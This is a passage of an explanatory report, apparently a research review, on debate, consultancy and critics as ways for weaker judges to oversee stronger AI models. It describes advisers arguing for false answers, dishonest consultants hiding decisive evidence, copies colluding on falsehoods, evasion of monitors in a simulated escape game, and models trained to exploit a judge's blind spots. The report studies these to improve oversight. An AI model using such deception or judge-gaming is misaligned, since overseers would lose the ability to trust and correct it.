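Final accuracy takes a lot of resources to measure, and it doesn't show what caused the result. A model may get better at mathematics from practice rather than from debate, so researchers need a comparison run with the same judge and no opponent. A good result could also mean that the model never happened to try the arguments that would have fooled the judge. Finally, accuracy can be measured only on questions with known answers, but oversight is meant for questions whose answers aren't known.

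### What the judge believed beforehand

Judges who are right 60% of the time after a debate may have been just as accurate before it. Studies usually control for this with a separate test in which judges answer without a debate. Carro and colleagues instead asked each judge for an answer and a confidence rating before and after the debate. About half of the judges started with the wrong general belief, so the debate could correct judges as well as mislead them.

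One topic is supersonic passenger aircraft. Someone who believes that these aircraft never existed will probably also believe that American policy in the 1970s was about exploratory research rather than restricting an existing market. The debate is about this narrower policy question. Each judge answers twice, so the researchers can count how many judges the debate corrected and how many it misled. They then ask some judges another narrow question, such as whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight, to see whether a correction carried over.

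Average accuracy can hide opposite changes among judges. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief, its overall accuracy as a judge fell only slightly after the debates, from 52.3% to 50.8%. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% for judges with the true belief but fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for those with the false one. They told the model both to stay in character and to change its mind for sufficiently good reasons, so some of this may reflect how it resolved that conflict. The human judges actually held their beliefs, but their starting accuracy reflects how the researchers selected them, so it is weak evidence about people in general. Carro and colleagues wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

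Recchia and colleagues studied the belief, held by most AI users, that the model is usually right. They hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The participants first estimated how likely each of two answers was to be correct. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing it was usually but not always correct, and gave a new estimate. They gave a final estimate after about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also received six research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

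GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Final accuracy was 73% for participants with research questions and 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups would have done about as well by copying GPT-4's answers. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research even when that answer was wrong, though less than when it was right.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Several participants wrote that they trusted the model more because they had found nothing to contradict it. As in the contract example, finding no problem is evidence that there is none only if the searcher would probably have found one. Experts thought 39% of the research questions GPT-4 wrote about its own wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction.

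An earlier experiment with 192 people is closer to debate. The model alone was right 75% of the time, people who chatted with it 69%, and people who also read its arguments for both answers 73%. The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), reports that reading both arguments helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. Hearing a second side therefore seems to have reduced misplaced trust without making people more accurate than the model. Neither experiment included a debate with replies or an adviser trained to persuade. Such training would have made the adviser harder to resist.

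### Measuring the gap between judge and debater

A protocol that works when the debaters are slightly better than the judge may fail when they are much better. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat it, and uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated 400 Elo points below an opponent has about a 9% chance of winning.

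Each model has a general rating, based on how often people prefer its answers to other models' answers on the Chatbot Arena website. Engels and colleagues have the models play the oversight game against each other and rate each one separately on overseeing and on evading oversight. They fit lines to these ratings to measure how much general ability helps in each role. In debate, the overseer is the judge, and the evader plays both debaters and wins if the judge chooses the wrong answer. The debates last three rounds and cover 20 questions from each of four datasets.

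More capable models were better judges on three of the datasets, but their ratings were mostly flat on the fourth. More capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge. Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that a good judge could cope with very persuasive models. They also say this result is to be expected in an adversarial game. When both debaters are equally persuasive, their skill largely cancels out, so the result doesn't show how the judge would cope with one persuasive adviser and no opponent.

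They estimate from the fitted lines how often oversight would succeed if the evader's general rating were 400 points higher than the overseer's. The estimate is 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the social deduction game Mafia, 10.0% for spotting hidden backdoors in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape by an AI system. But random play almost never wins the other games, while a judge who picks a side at random is right in half of all debates, so debate's 51.7% is barely better than chance.

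It is also a projection. The models in the debate experiment had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, so the largest gap Engels and colleagues could observe was 274 points. Their debaters followed prompts and were not trained against the judge. They also did not test a lone adviser on the same questions, so their figures describe how accuracy after a debate might change as the gap grows, but not how much of that accuracy the second side provides.

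## When has debate beaten a single adviser in experiments?

The most recent comparison with human judges is the October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues. They had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about topics such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes before non-expert judges. The judges had no text to consult and no tool for verifying quotations, and the researchers told them not to look anything up, so they could check a claim only against the other claims and what they already knew.

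Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. In the debates, two copies of Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three turns of at most 100 words. In the assigned consultancies, a single copy defended one of the statements. Different people took part in each condition.

| | Debate (92 judges) | Assigned consultancy (80 judges) |
|---|---|---|
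| Right before | 41.3% | 51.25% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.75% |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 and 68 | 57 and 73 |

The improvement after debates was statistically significant (p = .028). The consultant changed more people's minds than the debates did, but about as often for the worse as for the better, and it raised their confidence more. One would expect this if many judges simply believed an adviser whose side didn't depend on the truth.

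The direct evidence that debate beat the adviser is weaker than these two results suggest. The final scores differ by about nine points, but by a rough calculation, groups of this size would differ by that much by chance about a quarter of the time. The changes in accuracy differ by about 19 points, but the debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve.

None of these people were accurate judges, so the result is mainly about whether they favoured the truth after hearing both cases. One debate suggests how they could do so even though they couldn't look anything up. The debater for the true statement about American policy on supersonic flight mentioned Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. The other debater, who hadn't yet seen this argument, claimed that a government can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist. A judge who remembers Concorde can settle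 that point, but a lone adviser defending the false statement would have had no reason to mention Concorde.

Carro and colleagues did not test open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which side to argue. Without any help, five leading AI models chose the right statement between 84% and 93% of the time. If Opus 4.5 had been free to choose, it would probably have been right about as often, and people who simply believed it might have scored far above 57.6%.

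Combining several human verdicts raised accuracy further. The researchers later grouped the judges in threes and took each group's majority vote, which was right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% after. Giving more confident judges more weight raised the final figure to 65.3%. In a separate condition, talking to each other after reading a debate made judges more confident but left their accuracy at about 62%.

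### AI judges moved in different directions

The judges GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 both started at about 85% accuracy. After debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by about six points and Sonnet 4's fell by about six, though the drop could be due to chance. Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after consultancies, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = .041), and its final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats.

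GPT-5.2's result shows that debate can help a fairly accurate judge, but Carro and colleagues ran AI-judged consultancies only with Sonnet 4, so the result doesn't show whether debate helps more than a single adviser would. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 92.9% to 96.0%, which could be chance, and the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o hardly changed. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

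One tentative explanation from the researchers is that debate works best when the debaters are somewhat more capable than the judge. Sonnet 4 may be too close in capability to Opus 4.5 to benefit, and Gemma may be too weak to follow the arguments. Human judges fit this explanation badly, since they were presumably at the largest disadvantage. The researchers also note that people and models differ in more than capability.

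The difference between the formats was clearer when the researchers instructed the judge, Sonnet 4, to hold a true or false general belief. After consultancies, its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% with the false one. In both cases, the consultant moved it away from the belief it had been given. After debates, it moved slightly further towards that belief. Debate therefore protected a correct judge from a bad adviser, but it also gave a mistaken judge an argument for keeping its false belief.

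### Judges who could check quotations but not read the text

Most earlier experiments used QuALITY, the reading test with long stories. Parrish and colleagues ran the first ones in 2022, with human debaters and judges who had some access to the story. The debates lasted only one or two turns, and neither length significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to Kenton and colleagues.

In 2023, Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge completely. They recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 members of its debate team, to act as debaters, consultants and judges. The debaters and consultants could read the whole story and quote short passages, which the software highlighted as genuine. The judge could therefore be almost certain that a quotation was real, but not that the conclusions people drew from it were right. The judge decided when to stop and lost a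 few points for each extra round.

The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the consultancies began four months after the debates and the group of participants changed over time.

Debate beat consultancy even though debaters revealed less of the story to the judge, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8% for consultants. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent would have had a reason to quote that evidence. Michael and colleagues also suggest that debaters need fewer quotations because the judge can put some trust in a claim the opponent fails to refute.

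The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants. Human judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a human consultant did. They were right 74% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the right answer. An opponent adds little if the first adviser lies badly and the opponent rarely finds the passage that would expose the lie.

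Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Their judges also couldn't read the stories but could see which quotations were genuine. In the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model with no access to the story picked the most persuasive one. Debates and consultancies both had three rounds and a 900-word limit.

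| Who argued, and who judged | Judge alone | Assigned consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, judged by people (Michael and colleagues) | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4, judged by people (Michael and colleagues) | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, judged by people (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, judged by an AI model (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

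People judged debates more accurately than consultancies whether they only read a transcript (p = 0.001) or also asked questions (p = 0.048). Asking questions didn't make them more accurate in debates, although it let them steer the debaters towards points they were unsure about.

The effect of persuasiveness matters more for the choice between one adviser and two. When Khan and colleagues selected for more persuasive arguments, AI judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Debaters gained a larger advantage from arguing for the truth, while consultants improved more at arguing for false answers than for true ones. The researchers suspect the consultants' result arises because models trained to be honest start out bad at arguing for falsehoods, and selection lets them find deceptive approaches.

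This supports Akbir Khan over Roger, since better arguments increased the true case's advantage only when the judge heard both cases. But Roger's premise held on average. A score of 54% in assigned consultancy means that the AI judge believed true consultants eight percentage points more often than false ones. For the human judges, who scored 78%, the gap was 56 points. However, Roger needs the true case to have the advantage on each question, which these averages don't show.

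### How much of the advantage is evidence?

In the experiment with human judges, a single adviser raised accuracy from 60% to 78%, and two opposing sides raised it to 88%. The AI judge's accuracy rose by only six points with a single adviser and by another 22 with two sides. The total length of the arguments was the same in both formats, so the extra gain must come from what the second side chose to include or from the two sides arguing against each other.

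Debate's advantage seems to have come mostly from the choice of quotations. Kenton and colleagues point out that in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, judges reached better verdicts when they saw only the quotations than when they also saw the arguments. Extra rounds of debate didn't help either, although debaters would normally use replies to expose the flaws in an opponent's case. When human judges chose wrongly after a debate, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had made a weak case, usually because of poorly chosen quotations.

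The arguments are somewhat useful, because someone has to know which passages support which answer. But a debater who does this is more like a second researcher with an incentive to look for contrary evidence than the cross-examiner in the theory. The benefit also depends on the verification tool. Khan and colleagues note that without it, the dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge couldn't tell.

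In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether the result held beyond QuALITY. They used 128 questions from each of nine sets and had Gemini 1.5 Pro argue before four AI judges. Three of the sets had a text that the judge couldn't read. On these, debate beat both assigned consultancy and unaided answers for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, which did no better with a debate than alone.

### When the judge sees everything

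On the other six sets, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Five contained only text, with questions on mathematics, logic, general knowledge, common misconceptions and graduate-level science, and the sixth also used images. Debate still beat assigned consultancy, but its advantage over the judge's unaided answers mostly disappeared. The table shows the results for the five text-only sets.

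| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

On the questions with images, where only Gemini 1.5 Pro could act as judge, the difference between debate and answering alone could also be due to chance (p = 0.11).

Debate's win over consultancy here is weak evidence for adding a second side. As the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro did best on the text questions by itself, worse with a debate and worst with a consultant. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time and misled a judge that could have answered without it. Debate did less harm than the consultant, but using no adviser would also have reduced the harm.

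Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and the judge had made a logical error in 11 of those. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge didn't use it. The theory assumes a judge that checks arguments correctly, so these debates didn't meet its assumption.

The other 12 debates were about the questions on common misconceptions. Six of these questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by defending a reading that suited its answer. An opposing debater can't easily settle what an unclear question means, even though it can expose a false step in an argument.

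The researchers suggest that some of the weak results may have arisen because judging a debate is unfamiliar to AI models, which developers train and select largely for answering questions directly. None of the four AI judges had been trained to judge debates, and a little training might help. This explanation would also be consistent with the success of human judges.

In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate helped human judges even though no text was hidden from them. These judges lacked most of the relevant facts, which the debaters could supply from memory. The AI judges probably knew many of these facts from their training, and Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it provides missing information and less when it has to overturn an existing belief. When judges had the information, debate still gave a small benefit to GPT-3.5 in 2024 and GPT-5.2 in 2026,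 but not to other judges. Other experiments from 2026, with a proposer and a critic, tested for this remaining benefit more directly.

### When the adviser chooses its own side

The comparisons so far use assigned consultancy, the weaker of the two baselines. Kenton and colleagues also examined open consultancy and open debate by reusing their transcripts. For open consultancy, they kept the transcripts in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly. For open debate, they treated the debater assigned that answer as having chosen it.

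In open consultancy, judges were about as convinced by a consultant who was wrong as by one who was right. Adding an opponent made them much better at noticing wrong choices, but also somewhat more likely to reject right ones. On questions with a hidden text, judges were more accurate overall with a consultant than in open debate. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well in both formats, while weaker judges did better with the consultant.

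This happened because the model usually chose correctly. It was right on 88% of the hidden-text questions, so for each percentage point of accuracy that debate loses when the model is right, it has to gain more than seven when the model is wrong to break even. On the questions with images, where the model was right 71% of the time, it would have to gain only about 2.5. An opponent is more useful when the adviser makes more mistakes, or when approving a mistake does more harm than rejecting a good answer. Kenton and colleagues think catching mistakes may matter most in training, where the model would learn from any error the judge approved.

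Roger wasn't surprised that judges did badly when the model itself was mistaken, because his proposal relies on the consultant knowing the answer. He had also tried to compare these results with the judges' unaided accuracy, and his comments prompted the researchers to look for bugs and correct some results. The results here are from the July 2024 version.

In the same exchange, Roger suggested a way to test his proposal without any training. A consultant could write eight arguments for each answer and submit the one the judge found most convincing. If that argument was usually for the true answer, the result would support his claim that the truth is easier to argue for. He acknowledged that the test would give the consultant unrealistically good knowledge of the judge. It would still be closer to his proposal than the transcripts were, because the consultants in the transcripts were assigned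 a side instead of choosing the one they expected to win with.

### Two answers and older models

All of these experiments gave the judge two answers, one of which was right. One side in each debate therefore defended the right answer, and the judge could find it just by spotting a flaw in the wrong one. When a model writes a contract or a computer program, both debaters may be defending flawed drafts, and the judge will then approve a flawed draft whoever wins. The questions were also short, and most needed a fact or a passage more than a long chain of reasoning. According to the theory, debate should help most with problems that need such reasoning.

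The models that argued in the 2023 and 2024 experiments are several generations old. Opus 4.5 is the most recent debater in this group, and it argued only about simple factual statements. Developers had also trained these models to be honest, which probably made their false cases weaker than a deceptive model's would be. The results for human consultants in 2023 and more persuasive AI consultants in 2024 suggest that a lone adviser with an assigned side would be more dangerous if it were better at lying. It is less certain whether an opponent could match a better liar, because in both experiments the honest debater became more skilled along with the dishonest one.

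## Does the gain come from opposition or from a second look?

Compared with a single adviser, debate adds a second voice, opposed rewards and repeated replies. Most experiments so far changed more than one of these at once, so they can't show which one helped the judge. Other designs remove them one at a time.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tested debate without the replies, using QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. In this "double consultancy", one consultant argues for each answer without seeing the other's speeches, and the judge reads both cases side by side. This closed most of the accuracy gap between assigned consultancy and debate, although, unlike debate, it didn't become more accurate as training made the models more persuasive. On these questions, most of debate's advantage therefore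 seems to come from giving the judge two cases to compare rather than from the debaters answering each other.

### A critic who may agree

Double consultancy still has two opposing sides. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested a format in which the second model doesn't have to oppose the first. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic, a copy of the same model, decides whether the solution is right and argues for that view. In the prompts, the researchers tell the two models that both can win if the solution is right and the critic says so. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. The baseline is open consultancy, which has no critic. Neither format makes a model argue for something it doesn't believe, so comparing them mostly shows what the critic adds.

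The tasks were 976 programming contest problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution. The gains below are in points of macro-F1, which weights the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions equally. One point is 0.01.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate over open consultancy |
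|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65.2% | 14.0 points (p < .001) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 12.5% | 14.0 points (p < .001) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 28.8% | 15.7 points (p = .003) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59.0% | 1.4 points (p = .23) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 52.0% | −0.2 points (p = .93) |

The last two results don't prove that the critic had no effect, because the experiment could have missed a gain of three to five points.

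The first result depends a good deal on the judge's prompt. The original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example itself. When the researchers removed these and similar instructions, the consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.774 and the debate score only from 0.833 to 0.847, so the gain shrank to 7.3 points. About half of the original gain therefore came from a prompt that put consultancy at a disadvantage. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more robust estimate for this pair. They didn't repeat the puzzles with the simpler prompt, so the two puzzle gains may be inflated as well. However, the simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every format, partly because that judge more often failed to give its verdict in the required form.

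Where the critic helped, it mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong solutions. Wrongful acceptances fell from 16.0% to 8.7% of all verdicts for the larger Qwen pair, from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus. Wrongful rejections didn't increase for any of them. But in the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, an opponent that always had to disagree also made judges somewhat more likely to reject right answers. The tasks and models were different, but a critic that can agree with a good solution has an obvious advantage in avoiding wrongful rejections.

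### What a second consultant and extra replies added

A second model also adds computation and gives the judge more text to read, and either could explain the gain. Elasky and colleagues tested this on code with two consultants, who each wrote and defended a solution without seeing the other's. The judge then ruled on both. For the larger Qwen pair, macro-F1 rose from 0.695 with one consultant to 0.717 with two, which could be chance (p = .24). For the smaller pair, it fell from 0.694 to 0.638 (p = .003). The researchers call this test preliminary, and they didn't run it on the puzzles.

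The second consultant had a different job here than in Arnesen's test of double consultancy, which may explain why the results look opposite. On the QuALITY questions, it defended the rival answer, so any evidence it found counted against the first consultant. The second consultant on code defended its own program and said nothing about the first one, so the judge heard more advocacy even though nobody had looked for the bug in the first program.

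Replies after the critic's opening speech added almost nothing. For the three pairs that gained from debate, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them on 94% to 99% of problems. Leaving the replies out cut the cost of each verdict to between about a quarter and a half of what it was, not counting the cost of writing the solution. For the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, replies changed 132 of 988 verdicts, 104 of them from rejection to acceptance, but its accuracy hardly changed. Elasky and colleagues limit this finding to verdicts on finished answers, since replies that don't change a verdict might still be useful in training.

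### When a judge can use a critic

The researchers use two conditions to explain the split between the pairs. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. The judge must also check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was little or no better than the judge at classifying proposed solutions. The gpt-oss critic did slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic did only 0.7 points better. Both critics still solved more problems than their judges, as the debaters did in all five pairs, so it isn't enough for the critic to be the stronger model. It also isn't enough that checking is easier than solving. The debater models solved 60% to 74% of the problems and could correctly classify 76% to 91% of proposed solutions, but this gap was also large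 in the two pairs that gained nothing.

To see whether judges checked the arguments, the researchers had Claude Opus read a selection of the judges' explanations. It counted a verdict as verified if the judge had done some work of its own, such as tracing the program, deriving the rule or constructing a counterexample. The table shows how often correct verdicts were verified.

| Judge | Solution only | Solution and its defence | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
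|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The two judges at the bottom did less checking once a critic was present, as if somebody else had already done it.

Two of the programming problems show the difference. In one, the program must build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposed program accepted any *s* of at least *n*. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge reran the examples from the problem statement, found no mistake and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, an input neither debater had used, and found that the program built a tree with a total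 of 5.

In the other problem, the program should have printed 1 for the input 0, but it printed 4. The gpt-oss critic named this input but wrongly said the program would print 0. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for 0, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. The judge could have caught both mistakes by following three lines of code.

The verification rates are uncertain because they come from a single AI rater whose labels no person has checked. Even when a judge did some checking, the check may not have decided the verdict. In the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, as one would expect if the judge simply adopted the critic's opinion. The researchers have since said that much of the gain probably came from the critic's better classification, with the judge more or less rubber-stamping it. If so, these judges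 were useful mainly because they deferred to the model that classified better.

### How the judge's ability changes the critic's value

As judges get better at checking small claims, they can make more use of a critic. But a judge who can already assess the whole solution as well as the critic can has little to learn from the critic.

Gemini 3 Flash is close to the first case. It was far from accurate as a judge, solving only one puzzle in eight by itself, but it was a fairly sound checker because it could compare a proposed rule with the example grids. It gained 14 points from debate.

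Elasky and colleagues tested the second case by giving the larger Qwen pair's transcripts to a stronger judge, the model that had written them. Debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points, mostly because the consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.805. The debate score barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.837. With both the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, the advantage was 1.9 points, which could be chance (p = .12). The stronger judge could find most of the faults that the weaker one had needed the critic to point out.

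Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the researchers present their explanation as a hypothesis. The two pairs that gained nothing failed both conditions, so their results can't show whether failing only one would make a critic useless. The researchers also chose the conditions after seeing which pairs gained.

In later runs on competition mathematics, the gpt-oss pair did benefit from debate, scoring 0.746 macro-F1 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy. A pair that gains nothing on one task can therefore gain on another. But the same judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, without a defence or a critic. On this task, the critic seems to have only offset the harm done by the proposer's arguments, and the developer could have avoided that harm by not showing those arguments to the judge.

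### Is a critic who may agree still a debater?

Julian Michael doubted that this design tests debate at all and said it looked more like a grader with some extra scaffolding. The researchers accepted that their format isn't adversarial and said they wanted to test both it and the zero-sum format in training. Under a possible reward scheme they described, one model would gain and the other would lose when they disagree. When they agree, neither would gain, and both would be penalised if the answer is wrong.

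On tasks without an answer key, however, someone has to notice that an answer is wrong before either model can be penalised. Two copies that agreed on a falsehood the judge couldn't detect would not be penalised. Irving and colleagues wanted opposed rewards to prevent this collusion. The experiment shows that a critic can be useful without being hostile when both models are trying to be right, but it doesn't show what would happen if they weren't.

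Elasky and colleagues argue for letting critics agree because a critic who must object will sometimes invent a fault. Even their critics, who were free to agree, did this, rejecting a correct solution in about 1% to 2% of puzzles and 3% to 11% of programming problems. Invented faults are more common in code because an incorrect trace of a program looks plausible to a judge who isn't running it. The researchers therefore want to reward critics for testable objections, such as an input on which the program fails, rather than for disagreeing.

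### Selecting the harshest critiques

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tried the opposite approach, requiring its critics to argue that the solution was wrong and forbidding them to concede. The researchers then tested how much it helped to make the critics more effective.

The researchers generated many outputs and selected the ones that scored best with the judge, instead of training the models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. The judge, a weaker model called Qwen3.6-35B, read each solution with each of its critiques and estimated the probability that the solution was right. The researchers then calculated which solution would win if the proposer picked its best from a sample and the critic used either its most damaging critique or an ordinary one. They measured how often the winning solution was right.

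Suppose the judge gives a wrong solution a score of 0.7 and a right one 0.6. Without a critic, the proposer submits the wrong one. Ordinary critiques might lower the scores to 0.3 and 0.55, so the right solution wins. The harshest critiques might lower them further, to 0.1 and 0.4, but the right solution was already winning. Stronger critiques help only if they change which solution scores higher.

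This is roughly what happened on average. The group used 28 questions drawn from programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles, and mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which software can verify proofs.

| Task | Selecting solutions with no critic | Adding an ordinary critic | Adding a reply from the proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Accuracy fell as the judge's scores rose | Counteracted the fall | Helped further |
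| Grid puzzles | Accuracy rose by about 20 points | Helped | Helped further |
| Lean proofs | Vulnerable to exploiting the judge | Reduced the exploitation | Lowered accuracy |

On all three tasks, selecting the most damaging of ten critiques instead of using an ordinary one made almost no difference, and the same was true of selecting the best replies. Giving the proposer as much room to think as a full debate takes up accounted for the gains on Lean proofs, but not for those on the other two tasks.

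In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over many critiques had a large effect. Picking out the harshest critique had little effect, except on programming problems where the proposer could reply. The critics therefore seem more like a panel of reviewers, whose individual errors tend to cancel out, than like a single determined opponent.

Results differed between questions in ways the averages don't show. Stronger critics helped on five of the ten programming problems, mainly because they produced a numerical counterexample. On another problem, even the best critic failed to find a counterexample, and selecting harsher critiques made the outcome worse.

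One of the published counterexamples also shows how little the judge was checking. A walker starts at the middle of three places in a row and keeps moving to a random neighbouring place until it has visited them all. The first step takes it to one end, and from there it needs four more steps on average to reach the other end, so the answer is 5, but the proposed formula gives 6. A weak critique also gave the answer as 6, with the conclusion that the formula worked in this case, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. A strong critique gave the answer as 4, and the judge's probability fell to zero. The judge was right to reject the solution, even though the strong critique's answer was wrong too. It had to reply with a single word, without any reasoning, so it had no chance to work out the answer.

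Arcadia Alignment leaves open the possibility that opposition helps. Its estimates become noisier as selection gets stricter, so it could have missed a small benefit, and such a benefit might appear only once proposers have learned to get past an ordinary critic. The critics also couldn't reason in private, and they often raised several false objections before a real one, by which time the judge may have stopped believing them. More importantly, every critic in the experiment was prompted to be hostile. The result shows that making a hostile critic more effective added little, but the experiment didn't test whether a neutral reviewer would have done as well. Neither this group nor Elasky and colleagues used the same questions to test both a critic that may agree and a critic that must object.

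The two experiments gave conflicting results on replies, and the critics' instructions may be part of the reason. A critic who has to attack every solution will attack correct ones too, so the proposer needs a chance to answer. The proposer has much less to answer when the critic can agree with a correct solution. If this is correct, replies are useful partly because they counter the mistaken objections that forced opposition produces.

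### When both models miss the same error

A second look depends on the second model noticing something the first one missed. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic was a copy of the proposer. Their figures imply that it endorsed 22% of wrong solutions in the Gemini pair, 27% in the larger Qwen pair and about half in the Opus and gpt-oss pairs. In the endorsed wrong solutions that the researchers examined, the critic had nearly always accepted the proposer's framing of the problem and checked the solution against it.

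A standard measure of shared errors compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, for an expected agreement of 82%. If they instead agree on 96%, then k = (0.96 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.78. Out of 1,000 questions, the proposer gets 100 wrong. An independent critic would also be wrong on 10 of these, so it could catch the other 90. A critic that agrees with the proposer on 96% of questions is wrong on 80 of them, so it could catch only 20, even though it is just as accurate overall.

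*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by accounting for the models' probabilities. Nine models then judged other models' answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%. Part of the correlation arises because more accurate models also resemble good judges more, but a weaker relationship remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

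In all five pairs tested by Elasky and colleagues, the judge came from the same model family as the debaters, so all three models could overlook the same fault. Opposed rewards would encourage a critic to search harder, but would not give it the knowledge to recognise an error it shares with the proposer.

Using a critic from another developer may become a less effective remedy as models become more capable. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even across developers. They used multiple-choice tests and models available by early 2025, and didn't establish what causes the similarity. They also didn't test debate, where a critic might still find a fault in a solution to a problem it would have got wrong by itself.

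## Does the judge stay reliable when models are trained to win its approval?

Most models in the experiments so far were only prompted, not trained on the judge's decisions, so the judge's mistakes didn't affect how they argued later. In training, a model is rewarded when the judge wrongly approves its argument, which can teach it to argue that way again.

Suppose a judge reads 500 right answers and 500 wrong ones. It accepts all the right answers and 25 of the wrong ones, so it is 97.5% accurate. The 25 have something in common, such as a confident appeal to a rule that doesn't apply. If a model trained to win the judge's approval learns to do this in every wrong answer, the judge will accept all 500, and its accuracy will fall to 50% even though the judge hasn't changed. An accuracy test before training measures the judge's average accuracy on answers that the trained model may no longer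 give, so it can't show that the judge will resist exploitation.

### Good judges before training

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small language models on school mathematics problems, with other models as judges. The judges saw each problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions before training. The table shows how often five of the judges accepted wrong solutions from the smaller model. The second column gives the probability that the judge initially scored a random correct solution above a random wrong one.

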